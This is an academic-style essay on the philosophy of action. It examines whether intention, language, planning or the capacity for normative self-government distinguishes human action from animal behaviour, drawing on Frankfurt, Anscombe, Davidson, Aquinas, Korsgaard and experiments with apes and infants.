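# What separates human action from animal behaviour: intention, language, planning and culpability

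## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers of action study what people do, as opposed to what merely happens to them. Alvarez, in *Agents, Actions and Reasons*, describes the subject as an attempt to account for the behaviour that marks human beings out as "rational animals", in Aristotle's phrase, and that gives others grounds to judge them and hold them responsible. That description implies a comparison with other animals, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces back at least to Plato and Aristotle. A fire is active in a thin sense when it burns a log. Ants building a nest, or a cat stalking a bird, act in a sense that the fire does not. According to this tradition, people who make phone calls, protest against an injustice or knit a sweater do something more, because they use their reason in what they do. Philosophers have looked for this difference in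 intention, language, planning and blame, and some doubt that it exists.

### Action and mere happening

An action is something an agent does, as opposed to something that happens to it or in it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated this distinction in 1978 with an example that *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2022) retells. A spider moves its legs as it travels across the ground. Then a child ties strings to the legs and works them like a puppeteer, so that they move in exactly the same way. The spider is acting in the first case but not in the second, where the child makes the movements.

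People's lives contain the same contrast, as when a woman raises her arm or somebody else lifts it for her. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left of raising one's arm once we take away the arm's going up. A common answer has been something in the mind, such as a desire, an act of will or an intention. Frankfurt thought the spider ruled that answer out, and the lecture slides *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* set out his reasoning step by step. Spiders' lives contain the same contrast between acting and mere happening as human lives, but spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders and, if the contrast is the same, cannot explain it in people either.

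Spiders may have intentions. A companion set of slides, *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, describes *Portia labiata*, a spider from the Philippines that stalks spitting spiders. A head-on approach would put it in its prey's line of fire, so it takes a detour and arrives from behind. If this detour counts as carrying out a plan, Frankfurt chose a poor example, but he could make the same argument with a simpler creature that moves its own legs. His argument depends more on the claim that the contrast between moving one's limbs and having them moved by someone else is the same in spiders and people. A philosopher who thinks human action is special at every level could reply that the word "do" covers two different contrasts. But when someone else moves their limbs, spiders and people seem to lose the same thing, which is their own guidance of the movement. Frankfurt's account of action rests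 on this kind of guidance while the agent is moving, and requires no particular thought beforehand.

It is less certain where action begins among simpler organisms. Steward considers the paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by means of tiny hairs. Researchers have linked its direction of travel to a fairly small number of factors, including the temperature and acidity of the water. If those factors fix every movement, the paramecium itself settles nothing, and the case for calling it an agent is weak. A cow wandering across a field is a much better candidate. So it is easy to accept that cows do things, and probably that spiders do. It is harder to say what, if anything, is special about the things human beings do.

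### Purposive behaviour and intentional action

Much of what animals do is purposive behaviour, which is directed at a goal and adjusted to reach it, whether or not the agent thinks about the goal. O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, describes it as following a trajectory, so some events would disrupt it, others are part of it, and an observer can explain one part by its relation to another. Steward's example of nest-building birds shows why the definition doesn't require thought. A bird in its first breeding season carefully chooses moss and grasses and weaves them into a receptacle for eggs, though it has never laid any. It may have no idea what the nest is for, but it still gathers the material for the sake of the nest. Human beings behave like this too, as when someone whistles a tune at work with no purpose in mind.

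An intentional action is one done for a reason the agent has, so that asking the agent "Why?" makes sense. This definition comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote in *Intention* (1957) that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense" of that question applies. Most of the difficulty lies in saying which sense. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses everyday examples to distinguish it from two others. Asked why you say the cafeteria is serving french fries, you might answer that the sign said so, which is evidence. Asked why the lights went out, you might answer that a fuse blew, which is a cause. Asked why someone left the lecture, you might answer that he needed more coffee, which is a reason for acting and the kind of answer Anscombe was after.

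Reasons and causes are not always easy to tell apart. In an extract from the book in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, a person knocks a cup off a table and explains that a face at the window made them jump. That answer gives a cause, but not because it mentions something earlier than the act. "He killed my father" also does that, and it is plainly a reason for killing. Anscombe therefore looked at when the question "Why?" fails to apply. It fails when the agent can truthfully answer "I was not aware I was doing that". It also fails for involuntary movements, such as the spasm that sometimes jerks a person who is falling asleep. It still applies when the answer is "For no particular reason", since someone who says this accepts that the question was fair.

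Whether someone is aware of what he is doing depends on how one describes the act. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is oak or that it belongs to Smith, even though sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man and unintentionally struck his father with the same blow.

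Anscombe's best-known case shows how one movement can be intentional under some descriptions and not others. A man is pumping water into the cistern that supplies a house. Someone has contaminated the source with a slow and deadly poison, and has told him so. The people in the house are party chiefs, with their families, who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has calculated that if they die, good men will come to power. The man moves his arm up and down to work the pump, works the pump to replenish the water supply, replenishes it to poison the inhabitants, and poisons them to get better rulers. Each answer to the question "why?" describes the same movement more broadly, including more of what he means to bring about, and he acts intentionally under all of these descriptions. But he is also contracting certain muscles with Latin names, beating out a rhythm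 with the clicks of the pump, and casting a shadow on a rockery that looks like a face. If asked why he is doing any of these things, he will probably say he didn't know he was, so his movement is not intentional under those descriptions.

Anscombe then varied the case. Suppose the man knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. By her test, he no longer poisons the household intentionally, even though he knows he is poisoning it. Awareness is therefore necessary but not sufficient for intentional action. Anscombe saw the worry that a man might then settle what he intended just by saying so. Few readers will want to excuse the pumper, and a person can be to blame for harm he did not intend. Speaks suggests that people may be responsible for effects they did not bring about intentionally but should have known would follow.

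We cannot ask a spider or a cat Anscombe's question. This may show that they do not act intentionally, or only that they cannot answer. Anscombe accepted that animals have intentions.

### What a criterion must do

In this debate, a criterion is a feature proposed as the dividing line between human action and what other animals do. Every human agent must have the feature, which makes it necessary for being one, and no other animal can have it, which makes it sufficient to set an agent apart as human. The feature must also explain the difference between human action and what other animals do.

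The first two demands are easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that a speaker in Plato's *Statesman* characterises human beings as featherless bipeds. If no other animal fits that description, it distinguishes humans from other animals correctly, but it doesn't explain why people keep promises or pay their bills. Atomic number 79, by contrast, both identifies gold and explains its yellow colour. A feature can also be unique to human beings and still be a by-product of other capacities. Only people file tax returns, for example, but the capacities that allow them to do so would be the place to look for an explanation.

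The demand that a criterion hold of human agents might apply to each act or to each individual. If it applies to each act, intention faces a problem, because people absent-mindedly scratch itches and fiddle with their jewellery, and Steward counts these as actions although the person does not intend them. If it applies to each individual, a person must have the capacity but need not use it every time. O'Brien treats flexibility in the face of obstacles this way. People in the grip of a compulsion behave rigidly and may still be intentional agents, so O'Brien requires only that such an agent be capable of flexible behaviour. Infants, and adults who cannot speak or reason, are difficult cases for this second reading.

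Finally, the criterion may apply to the species rather than to each individual. On an Aristotelian view that Steward finds helpful, rationality characterises the kind *human being* and describes what its members are like when they develop as they are supposed to. A human being who never comes to reason is then no counterexample. But we can learn little from such a criterion about what a particular person is doing at a given moment, and anyone who excuses an infant because of its species must also decide what a single exceptional ape would prove. The word "human" is also ambiguous. It may cover all of *Homo sapiens*, or only the behaviourally modern populations, with their symbols and complex tools, whose way of life many researchers think was complete only by about 50,000 years ago. A capacity that every living adult has may have been missing in the earliest members of the species.

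Some philosophers and biologists object to looking for a line between human action and animal behaviour. *The Anthropological Difference* (2012) discusses two of their reasons, that human beings are biologically continuous with other animals and that Darwin's theory leaves no room for fixed essences of species. Neither reason seems enough to rule out such a line. A capacity can arise in small steps and still leave a wide gap between living species if the creatures that had it in part have died out. And a criterion for action does not also have to define the human species.

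### The argument against animal agency

A few philosophers have gone further than drawing a line within action and have denied that other animals act at all. Their arguments differ in detail but share a form, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out roughly as follows:

1. If a creature acts, it must have certain features.
2. Animals lack those features.
3. Therefore animals do not act.

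Philosophers differ over which feature action requires and animals lack. For Aristotle it was deliberation, at least for action in his full sense. For the American philosopher Donald Davidson it was belief, which he thought impossible without language. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion that animals do not act must also reject one of the two premises. Frankfurt's spider is a reason to do so. If the spider really does walk, then either walking does not require these features or spiders have them.

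Steward disputes the requirement. Research on child development suggests that children treat things as agents before they attribute beliefs to them, and Steward infers that the basic idea of an agent is less demanding than Davidson supposed. A creature that can see things, want them and try to get them might satisfy it. How children acquire a concept, though, is only indirect evidence of what agency requires. A milder objection is that perhaps an agent must represent means and ends, but can do so with simpler mental abilities than the sceptics assume. Critics can also dispute the claim that animals lack the required features, and that dispute depends largely on experiments. Some philosophers argue that chimpanzees make the kind of plans that sceptics say they don't.

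Because of these replies, few people still defend the view that animals never act, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "moribund". But the same form of argument can still be used to conclude that animals never act intentionally, or never act as human beings do. This would separate human action from animal behaviour while allowing that a spider acts when it walks. A defender of this argument still has to show that human action requires the relevant feature and that no other animal has it.

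### Four candidates

O'Brien describes a cat and a child who each give up a goal. A hungry cat is stalking a pigeon when it notices a large dog approaching, so it gives up the hunt, retreats to lie in the sun, and watches. A hungry child is reaching for an apple when her friend frowns and begins to protest. The child hesitates, thinks that the apple is her friend's and that it would be wrong to take it, and decides to leave it. O'Brien stipulates that the cat has no thought of making a mistake and no sense of choosing between options, so the example is an illustration, not a finding about cats. Even so, the cat and the child have much in common, since both pursue a goal and change course when things change around them.

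Those who think the child is doing something no other animal does have four main proposals about what it is. The first, about intention, is that humans act for reasons they recognise as reasons, whereas other animals only pursue goals. The second, about language, is that only a creature that can speak and understand others can have the thoughts behind an intentional action. The third, about planning, is that humans decide now what they will do later, and let those decisions guide and limit the ones that follow. The fourth, about culpability, is that only humans can rightly be blamed for what they do or fail to do.

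## The view that only language users can act intentionally

Donald Davidson gave the best-known modern defence of the view that a creature needs language to act intentionally, in *Thought and Talk* (1975) and *Rational Animals* (1982). His argument concerns propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or intending whose content can be stated in a "that" clause, as when a woman believes that the shop is open. In the later essay, Davidson held that to be a rational animal is simply to have such attitudes, however confused or badly supported. He thought that snails and one-week-old babies have none.

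Set out as premises, his argument runs:

1. To act intentionally is to act for a reason.
2. To act for a reason, a creature must have beliefs.
3. To have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have a language.
5. No other animal has a language.
6. Therefore no other animal acts intentionally.

The first two premises come from Davidson's account of how people explain what they do. A man walks to the kitchen because he wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge. Without the belief, his wanting milk would not explain why he went there. This is a fairly ordinary description of the man, but Steward denies that action requires beliefs at all, and Hans-Johann Glock thinks some animals are sensitive to reasons without having thoughts about thoughts. Davidson also defined an action as an event that is intentional under at least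 one description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to commit him to saying that animals do not act at all, so even Frankfurt's spider would not be acting when it walks.

### From belief to language

Davidson defended the third premise with an argument about surprise. Suppose a man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and is surprised to find nothing. According to Davidson, to be surprised he must not only stop believing in the coin but also notice the contrast between his old belief and his new one, and so come to think that the old one was false. That is a belief about a belief, which requires the concept of belief. Davidson added that any creature that has beliefs will be open to surprises of this kind. A creature could be startled, however, without having any beliefs.

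Davidson took surprise seriously as a sign of thought, even in a creature that cannot speak. The philosopher Donald Weiss had imagined Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who hatches on Earth and grows up alone, without language, while people watch him through one-way mirrors. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal and tries to hammer it out, but fails. He paces, sits staring ahead for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss thought that Arthur must have reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and thoughts about them, but objected that Weiss's description of the scene assumed the answer.

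The fourth premise depends on what the concept of belief includes. A belief can be true or false, so anyone who has the concept must understand that things may not be as she believes. Davidson called this having the concept of objective truth. He argued that an animal can tell colours apart, learn where to find food, or react to a new stimulus as it did to an old one without showing that it has this concept, whereas people show it whenever they talk to each other. For example, two people who disagree about whether a shop is open must have the same shop in mind, and each must accept that there is a fact that makes one of them wrong.

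This makes speech sufficient for the concept, but the argument works only if speech is also necessary, and Davidson could not prove that. "I confess I do not know how to show this," he wrote, and he offered an analogy. A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a distant object but not its distance, because working that out takes a second sighting from another place. Davidson thought that two creatures who respond to the same object and talk to each other about it gain something like that second sighting, and with it the idea of a world that does not depend on what either of them thinks. He called this triangulation.

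He did not claim that every thought needs a sentence to express it, or that people cannot think what they cannot say. He also conceded that we explain and predict what dogs and even frogs do by attributing beliefs and desires to them, and that we have no practical alternative. But he compared this to an observer who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles and explains the path of one by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Her explanation is wrong, even though she may have no better one.

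The missile comparison shows that a useful explanation can be false, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanation is false for dogs. We can reject the observer's explanation of the missile because we know that engineers built it and that their desires and beliefs account for what it does. Nobody has a similar explanation for dogs, and Davidson accepted that many animals behave far more like people than missiles do.

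### The dog and the oak tree

Davidson had a separate argument about what exactly an animal could be said to believe. It starts from a story told by the American philosopher Norman Malcolm. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat, which runs towards an oak tree but swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up that oak tree, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

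Suppose a dog runs to an oak, apparently believing that a cat is up it, and the oak is also the oldest tree nearby. Davidson found it hard to make sense of the question whether the dog believes that the cat is up the oldest tree. Such a question does make sense when asked about a person. Oedipus believed that he was striking a stranger, not his father, although they were the same man. Philosophers call this feature of belief reports opacity: replacing one description of a thing with another description of the same thing may make a true report false. This matters for action too, because if nothing settles how the dog thinks of the tree, nothing settles under which description it is running to the tree intentionally.

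One might reply that the dog believes, *of* that tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answered that the dog must still think of it in some way. To think of it as a tree, he argued, the dog would need many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, have leaves or needles, and burn. No single one of these beliefs is required, but a creature with hardly any of them could not be said to be thinking about trees, and we have no idea how to find out whether a dog has them.

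The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* collects several replies. David Armstrong held that when we say what a dog believes, we ordinarily mean only to identify the situation its belief is about, using our own words for things the dog may think of quite differently. He and others also thought that experiments could narrow down the dog's way of thinking, for instance by testing whether it would bark up a telegraph pole in the same way. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected to the demand for a large background of beliefs. They argued that no two people share all their background beliefs about cats, so if the background fixes what a belief is about, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson might answer that he required only a good deal of overlap, not a fixed list. But then it is unclear why a dog's beliefs about cats, which might include that they run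 away, climb and smell a certain way, should be too few.

Stephen Stich, another American philosopher, asked in 1979 whether animals have beliefs and gave an answer he credited to his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." This seems a fair description of Malcolm's dog. Something in the dog guides it to the oak much as a belief would guide a person, but no English sentence describes it exactly.

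Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers* (2015), makes a simpler objection. Davidson's argument assumes that beliefs and sentences both have definite content, and concludes that a creature needs language to have beliefs. But two things can share a property without one requiring the other. Photographs and paintings both show colours, yet nobody needs paint to take a photograph. The argument would work only if nothing except language could have definite content, and Davidson did not show that. Roskies adds that people's own beliefs may not always have definite content. Even if thought did require something like a language, it might be an internal code of the kind Fodor proposed, which a creature could have without being able to speak or understand a word.

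Davidson said that the considerations raised by the dog example "do not amount to a demonstration" and at most make it probable that there cannot be much thought without language. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his argument about the concept of belief.

### Acting on arguments

The German philosopher Ralf Stoecker reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his 2009 essay *Why Animals Can't Act*. Keil (2021) sets out the argument in *Können nichtmenschliche Tiere handeln?* ("Can non-human animals act?"). Stoecker takes reasons to be facts rather than states of mind, so the rain itself is a reason for taking an umbrella. To explain how a creature comes to be guided by such facts as reasons, he looks at how children grow up. Adults discuss with them what to do, ask them why they did something, and expect them to do whatever the discussion favours. Stoecker calls this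 "public practical deliberation". Children later learn to carry on the discussion alone, and in his view, thinking is this pretended conversation. For Stoecker, actions in the strict sense are the things people do as a result of this training. An agent must therefore be able to act on arguments, meaning grounds on which one might reasonably act.

Stoecker holds that, strictly speaking, "there is no animal action, only behaviour", though he allows that animals act in a looser sense. He does not mean to belittle them. Showmen used to train bears to move like bad human dancers, and he does not hold it against bears that they cannot really dance, since they can do many things that no person can.

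Stoecker's account describes a real difference between people and dogs. A woman leaving the house without an umbrella may turn back because her husband has given her a good argument, but dogs do not respond to arguments. Keil asks, however, why being able to justify oneself to others should be part of the concept of action. Stoecker plausibly explains how human beings learn to act for reasons, but it does not follow that learning to talk is the only way to become an agent. If he defines action as whatever people can justify to each other, he excludes animals by definition rather than because of anything about them. Keil suggests starting from the more modest claim that human beings are the clearest example of creatures that act, whatever action turns out to be. This leaves open which other animals act and to what extent.

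### Three meanings of "concept of belief"

Roskies grants that other animals have no language in Davidson's sense, which includes understanding the speech of others. She disputes the third and fourth premises of his argument, arguing that "concept of belief" can mean at least three things and that the argument fails under each meaning.

In the most demanding sense, a creature has the concept if it can understand that someone else is mistaken about the world. Psychologists test for this with false-belief tasks. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality Theory* (2023) describes the standard one, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves, and another doll, Anne, moves it to her own box. The experimenter asks a child where Sally will think the marble is. On most accounts, children do not reliably give the right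 answer, the basket, until they are about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs, so the third premise is false in this sense of the concept.

Some psychologists think the standard task is too hard for reasons that have little to do with beliefs, since a child has to follow the question and hold back what she knows about where the marble really is. They have used tests without words, which rely on infants' tendency to look longer at something they did not expect. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that fifteen-month-old infants seemed to expect a person to act on a false belief. If these infants have the concept of belief when they can hardly speak, the fourth premise is false instead of the third. Roskies accepts that they may have only a forerunner of the concept. In that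 case these results do not refute the fourth premise, but the talkative two-year-olds still count against the third.

Great apes failed false-belief tests for many years. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, discusses a 2016 experiment by Christopher Krupenye and colleagues that had a different result. They used a method developed for infants, in which researchers record where the subject looks before a person acts. The apes tended to look towards the place where someone with a false belief would be expected to search.

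*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (2017) reports a second experiment, which is useful because looking is weak evidence and here the apes had to act. The best way to help a person depends on what he believes. If a man struggles to open a box he knows is empty, he presumably wants the box open. If he wrongly believes his belongings are inside, it would help him more to open the box where they really are. The apes, as a group, helped differently in the two situations.

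An ape might still manage this without any idea of belief, perhaps by expecting people to look for things where they last saw them. If the apes do understand false beliefs, they have the concept of belief in its most demanding sense without a language, and the fourth premise is false. If they do not, they may still have beliefs of their own. Davidson could conclude that they have none only by assuming the third premise, which the two-year-olds already put in doubt.

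Davidson could reply that he never had such a demanding concept of belief in mind, and Roskies thinks this is probably right. His remarks about truth and surprise fit a much weaker concept, which a creature has if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. But infants and monkeys seem to grasp this. In 1992 Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when events go against their expectations. Roskies concludes that infants and monkeys are surprised, and that by Davidson's own test they have the concept of belief without language.

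Davidson distinguished surprise from being startled, so he could say that Wynn's infants were only startled. However, they were reacting to one toy where there should have been two, so they must have kept track of the toys behind the screen, and it is hard to say what they lack that surprise requires. On the British philosopher Peter Carruthers's account of surprise, they lack very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this account, some mechanism in the creature detects a clash between "there is a coin in my pocket" and "there is no coin in my pocket". It then widens the eyes, raises alertness and directs attention to whatever caused the clash. The creature feels these changes but need not have any thought about its own beliefs. If Carruthers is right, Roskies cannot use the infants' stares to show that they have the concept of belief. But Davidson also loses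 his main support for the third premise, since a creature could be surprised and correct its beliefs without that concept.

A third meaning, between these two, requires a creature to credit others with states of mind but not to understand false beliefs. Apes do some of this. They go for food that a dominant ape cannot see and leave food that it can see. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (2022) describes an experiment in which a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. The chimpanzee usually rushed to the bucket first. But if a walkie-talkie had just called from the same direction, the chimpanzee waited longer, presumably because it thought the person was going to answer the call.

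Knowing what someone wants or can see does not amount to knowing what she believes. According to *Canine perspective-taking* (2023), children can work out what another person sees by about the end of their first year, but take at least two more years to understand that the same object may look different to her. Roskies found no compelling evidence that animals attribute beliefs as such, and allowed that this might require language. But she found no reason why a creature must attribute beliefs in order to have its own. If anything, attributing beliefs seems to depend on having them, since a creature could hardly have beliefs about beliefs unless it could already believe things.

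She thinks this is why the argument seems better than it is. The third premise is plausible if it means, weakly, that a believer must have some grasp of the difference between how things are and how it takes them to be, and the fourth is plausible if it means, more demandingly, that a full understanding of belief requires language. A reader who shifts between these meanings will accept both premises, but read this way they do not imply that believing requires language.

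Davidson's appeal to triangulation does not fill the gap in his argument. Two creatures can attend to the same object and respond to each other without words, and he did not explain why only speech would give them the idea of a shared world. Robert Lurz adds that people regularly attribute beliefs to dogs based on how dogs behave. Even if our confidence is unjustified, we clearly can make these attributions, and Davidson gave no reason why a creature without language could not attribute beliefs to another in the same way.

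### Language as evidence of thought

On a more charitable reading, Davidson was trying to show only that nobody could ever confirm that animals have beliefs, not that they have none. Too many different sets of beliefs would fit what Malcolm's dog does, and without speech we cannot choose between them. We can still say that the dog thinks the cat is up the oak, because this helps us predict what the dog will do, but we cannot tell whether it is literally true. This reading has some support in Davidson's discussion of monkeys that cry out at danger, where he said he was not arguing that they had no intentions or beliefs.

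Other passages are hard to reconcile with the charitable reading. In *Rational Animals*, Davidson stated his thesis as "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", and Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, takes him to have argued that language is both necessary and sufficient for propositional attitudes. This is the more natural reading of what Davidson set out to show, although the charitable reading is closer to what his arguments could support if they worked.

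Even this weaker conclusion is open to doubt. Davidson gave the example of a person who pulls on both ends of a piece of string. She might want to break it or to find out which of her hands is stronger, and we learn her aim when she tells us. But speech needs interpreting too, and Davidson thought that more than one interpretation of a speaker would always fit the evidence. If such uncertainty stops us from confirming that a dog has beliefs, it may also stop us from confirming that other people do. To avoid this, Davidson would have to say that speech reduces the uncertainty to a tolerable level, and that nothing else an animal does could. Roskies sees no reason to accept the second claim. Sensible, predictable behaviour may be evidence of belief in the way that a rash is evidence of Lyme disease, even though some people with the disease have no rash and many people with a rash do not have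 the disease.

If language is only evidence of thought, it cannot be the criterion that separates human action from animal behaviour. Language might help us recognise creatures that act intentionally, but it would not explain what makes them able to. The criterion would also misclassify some people, because toddlers reach for things on purpose before they can say much, and some adults with aphasia, who have lost much of their language through brain damage, still act intentionally. Whether human language is unique in some respect, such as recursion, matters little here unless intentional action requires that feature.

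Language may still affect which intentions a creature can have. The American philosopher John Searle, who accepts that animals have beliefs, argues that without language they cannot think about money or marriage, the distant past, or the days of the week. A dog may intend to get through the gate, but not to pay the rent on Friday. José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that a creature can reflect on a thought only by putting it into words, so animals can think only about things they could observe. These proposals would explain much of what people do and animals do not, without implying that animals never act intentionally. Part of the difference may also come from symbols, which an animal can learn to use without learning to talk. Roskies describes an experiment in which chimpanzees had to sort pairs of objects by whether the two in each pair were the same or different. Untrained chimpanzees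 failed, but those that had first learned symbols for "same" and "different" succeeded.

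## The view that human beings alone govern themselves by reasons

Aristotle distinguished human action from animal behaviour by deliberation rather than speech. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he separates the voluntary from choice (*prohairesis*), a decision reached by deliberating. Carron explains that Aristotle treats the voluntary as the broader notion and holds that children and other animals can also act voluntarily. A dog that runs to its bowl acts voluntarily because the movement starts in the dog and the dog can see where it is going, but it has not deliberated about whether to eat now or later.

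In his biological works, Aristotle applies *praxis*, his word for action, to what animals do in general. In his ethical works he reserves it for creatures that deliberate, and in the *Eudemian Ethics* he says that human beings are the only animals that originate action in this sense. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium*, that treatise gives a single account of how cognition moves both people and other animals from place to place. A thirsty animal sees water and drinks. A person who needs a cloak may have to work out that she must first make one, but her reasoning also leads from something she wants to something she does. On this account, human action is a kind of animal movement in which deliberation comes between the desire and the act.

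### Aquinas on human acts

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, adopts much of this view in his *Summa Theologiae*. In the article *Whether it belongs to man to act for an end*, he distinguishes human acts from mere acts of a human being. A human act comes from a deliberate will, and the person is master of it. Scratching one's beard while thinking about something else is only an act of a human being, because reason has not set its purpose. Aquinas therefore does not hold that everything people do differs from what animals do.

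In *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals*, Aquinas answers that animals act voluntarily, but only in an imperfect sense. He holds that a voluntary act must originate in the agent and involve some knowledge of its end, or goal. A sheep that sees grass knows its end only by perceiving it. A shepherd walking to market thinks of the market as his end and understands how the walk will get him there. He can deliberate about the journey and either go or stay, whereas the sheep moves to the grass at once. Aquinas thinks only the shepherd's kind of voluntary act is open to praise or blame.

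Aquinas holds that animals intend only in a secondary sense. To intend, he says in *Whether intention is within the competency of irrational animals*, is to tend towards something, which is true of both a mover and the thing it moves. An archer intends, in the proper sense, to hit the target because he directs the arrow there. The arrow tends towards the target only because the archer shot it. Aquinas compares animals to the arrow because natural instinct moves them towards their ends, and they do not think that they can reach an end by making a particular movement.

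In *Whether choice is to be found in irrational animals*, Aquinas considers an old story in which a hunting dog seems to reason. A hound following a stag comes to a crossroads. It sniffs at one road and then another, finds no scent, and sets off down the third without sniffing, as though it had reasoned by elimination. Aquinas replies that an arrow also flies as though it knew the way, and that the orderly movement of a clock comes from its maker's reason. He thought the hound's cleverness likewise comes from God, who ordered its nature. His evidence was that all animals with the same nature invariably act in the same way. This is poor evidence that the hound did not reason, since two dogs of the same breed can learn different things and behave differently as a result.

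### Korsgaard on being aware of one's grounds

In *Fellow Creatures*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2004) defends a modern version of the view, which allows that animals can learn a great deal. She takes from Immanuel Kant the idea that every action involves an incentive and a principle. The incentive is a perception or thought that presents something as attractive or repellent in a particular way, for instance as edible or dangerous. The principle determines what the agent does about things of that kind. A cat whose principle is to chase small scurrying creatures sees a mouse as something to chase, and chases it.

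Korsgaard calls an animal's principles its instincts, but she uses the word broadly enough to include learned responses. A puppy that has encountered a porcupine and a beehive will see both as things to avoid. She calls this ability to learn "intelligence" and attributes it to many animals.

Korsgaard also thinks that animals really act. The smell of a pie in the oven may make someone's mouth water and bring him to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action. She thinks this is because he takes going there to be appropriate in some way, while he has no such view about his saliva. She credits animals with a "primitively normative" version of this, such as a cat's automatic sense that a mouse is to be chased. She admits that it is hard to say exactly what this sense is in a creature that cannot reason.

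Korsgaard distinguishes rationality from intelligence. The cat is conscious of the mouse as something to chase, and this is the ground of its action. A rational animal is also conscious that she wants the thing in front of her and that wanting it inclines her to act, which Korsgaard calls being conscious of the ground "as a ground". Such an animal can ask whether she should do a certain thing for a certain purpose. She may find that the plan would not work, or she may give up the purpose itself because the act would be wrong. Kant thought that she could answer the question by asking whether she could will her principle as a law for everyone. *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies* (Mihailov, 2015) quotes his example of a man who needs money and feels like promising to repay a loan although he knows he can't. The man stops to ask whether it is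 permissible to get out of trouble that way.

Korsgaard calls this capacity normative self-government. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), she explains that a creature has it if thinking that it ought to act in a certain way can move it to do so. She thinks other animals lack the kind of self-restraint this capacity allows. When O'Brien's cat gave up its pigeon because a dog was coming, one instinctive response gave way to a stronger one, whereas the child left her friend's apple alone because she judged that taking it would be wrong.

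The same capacity applies to beliefs. An animal that has often been stung by bees may come to avoid anything that looks like a bee. A person can wonder whether all striped insects sting, and then find out. Korsgaard suspects that this is one reason people seem so much more intelligent than other animals.

She presents this as a distinction between two possible kinds of animal, with the species that belong to each to be settled by observation. She believes that only human beings are rational in her sense, but accepts that some other species on Earth might be. She does not infer that people may treat other animals however they like. In *Precis of fellow creatures* (2022), she argues that moral laws protect animals even though animals cannot take part in making them.

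### One motive in two forms

Korsgaard says that normative self-government belongs to the form of a motive rather than to its content. The content is what the agent is trying to do, such as help a friend or protect a child. The form is how the motive leads the agent to act. A mother's motive for defending her young can have the same content but take different forms.

On Korsgaard's account, human action differs from animal behaviour because a person can act on a judgement about her own motive. Suppose a man walks out of the trees near a bear and her cubs. The bear sees him as something to drive off, and she charges. Now suppose a woman in a park sees a stranger dragging her small son towards a car. She is terrified and wants to hit the man. Like the bear, she wants to protect her young and attacks to do it. But she may also be aware of her fear and her wish to hit him, ask herself whether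 the danger to her son justifies hitting someone, decide that it does, and hit him because she thinks she should.

It is harder to find a case that shows this difference. If the man turned out to be pulling the boy out of the way of a bicycle, the woman would stop, but the bear might also break off her charge if the man backed away, because he would no longer look like a threat. In a better case, the impulse remains. The man has let go of the boy and is holding up his hands. The woman is still furious and wants to hit him, but she holds back because she judges that her anger does not justify it. The opposite can also happen, as when an exhausted father has no wish to get up for a crying baby but does so because he thinks he ought to.

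People praise animals for maternal love. Korsgaard accepts that a moral theory such as David Hume's can make sense of this, since Hume recognised admirable qualities that require no moral thought. But she points out that nobody would blame an animal for being unprincipled or thoughtless.

The philosopher John McDowell makes a similar distinction without Kant's test of a universal law. An animal that runs from danger is responding to a real reason to run. For McDowell, a rational agent can respond to the danger *as* a reason, which means she can step back from her inclination to run and ask whether the danger is reason enough. A firefighter, for example, may agree that a building is dangerous and still go in.

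McDowell thinks that responding to reasons in this way requires concepts. In *Making Sense of Animals*, Hurley warns against inferring what reasons for action require from what reasons for belief require. Even if a creature needs concepts to have reasons for its beliefs, it may not need them to have reasons for its actions. Hurley's point makes it harder to say that an animal without concepts only seems to act for reasons. It need not contradict McDowell, who allows that the fleeing animal responds to a reason.

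### Korsgaard and de Waal

Korsgaard argued against a more gradual view in *Primates and Philosophers* (2006), where she and other philosophers responded to the primatologist Frans de Waal's account of how morality evolved. De Waal attacked what he called veneer theory, the idea that morality is a thin cultural layer over a selfish nature. He traced morality to sympathy, which he thought had developed by stages into the ability to understand what another individual needs and help accordingly. In his view, apes have the building blocks of morality but not morality itself.

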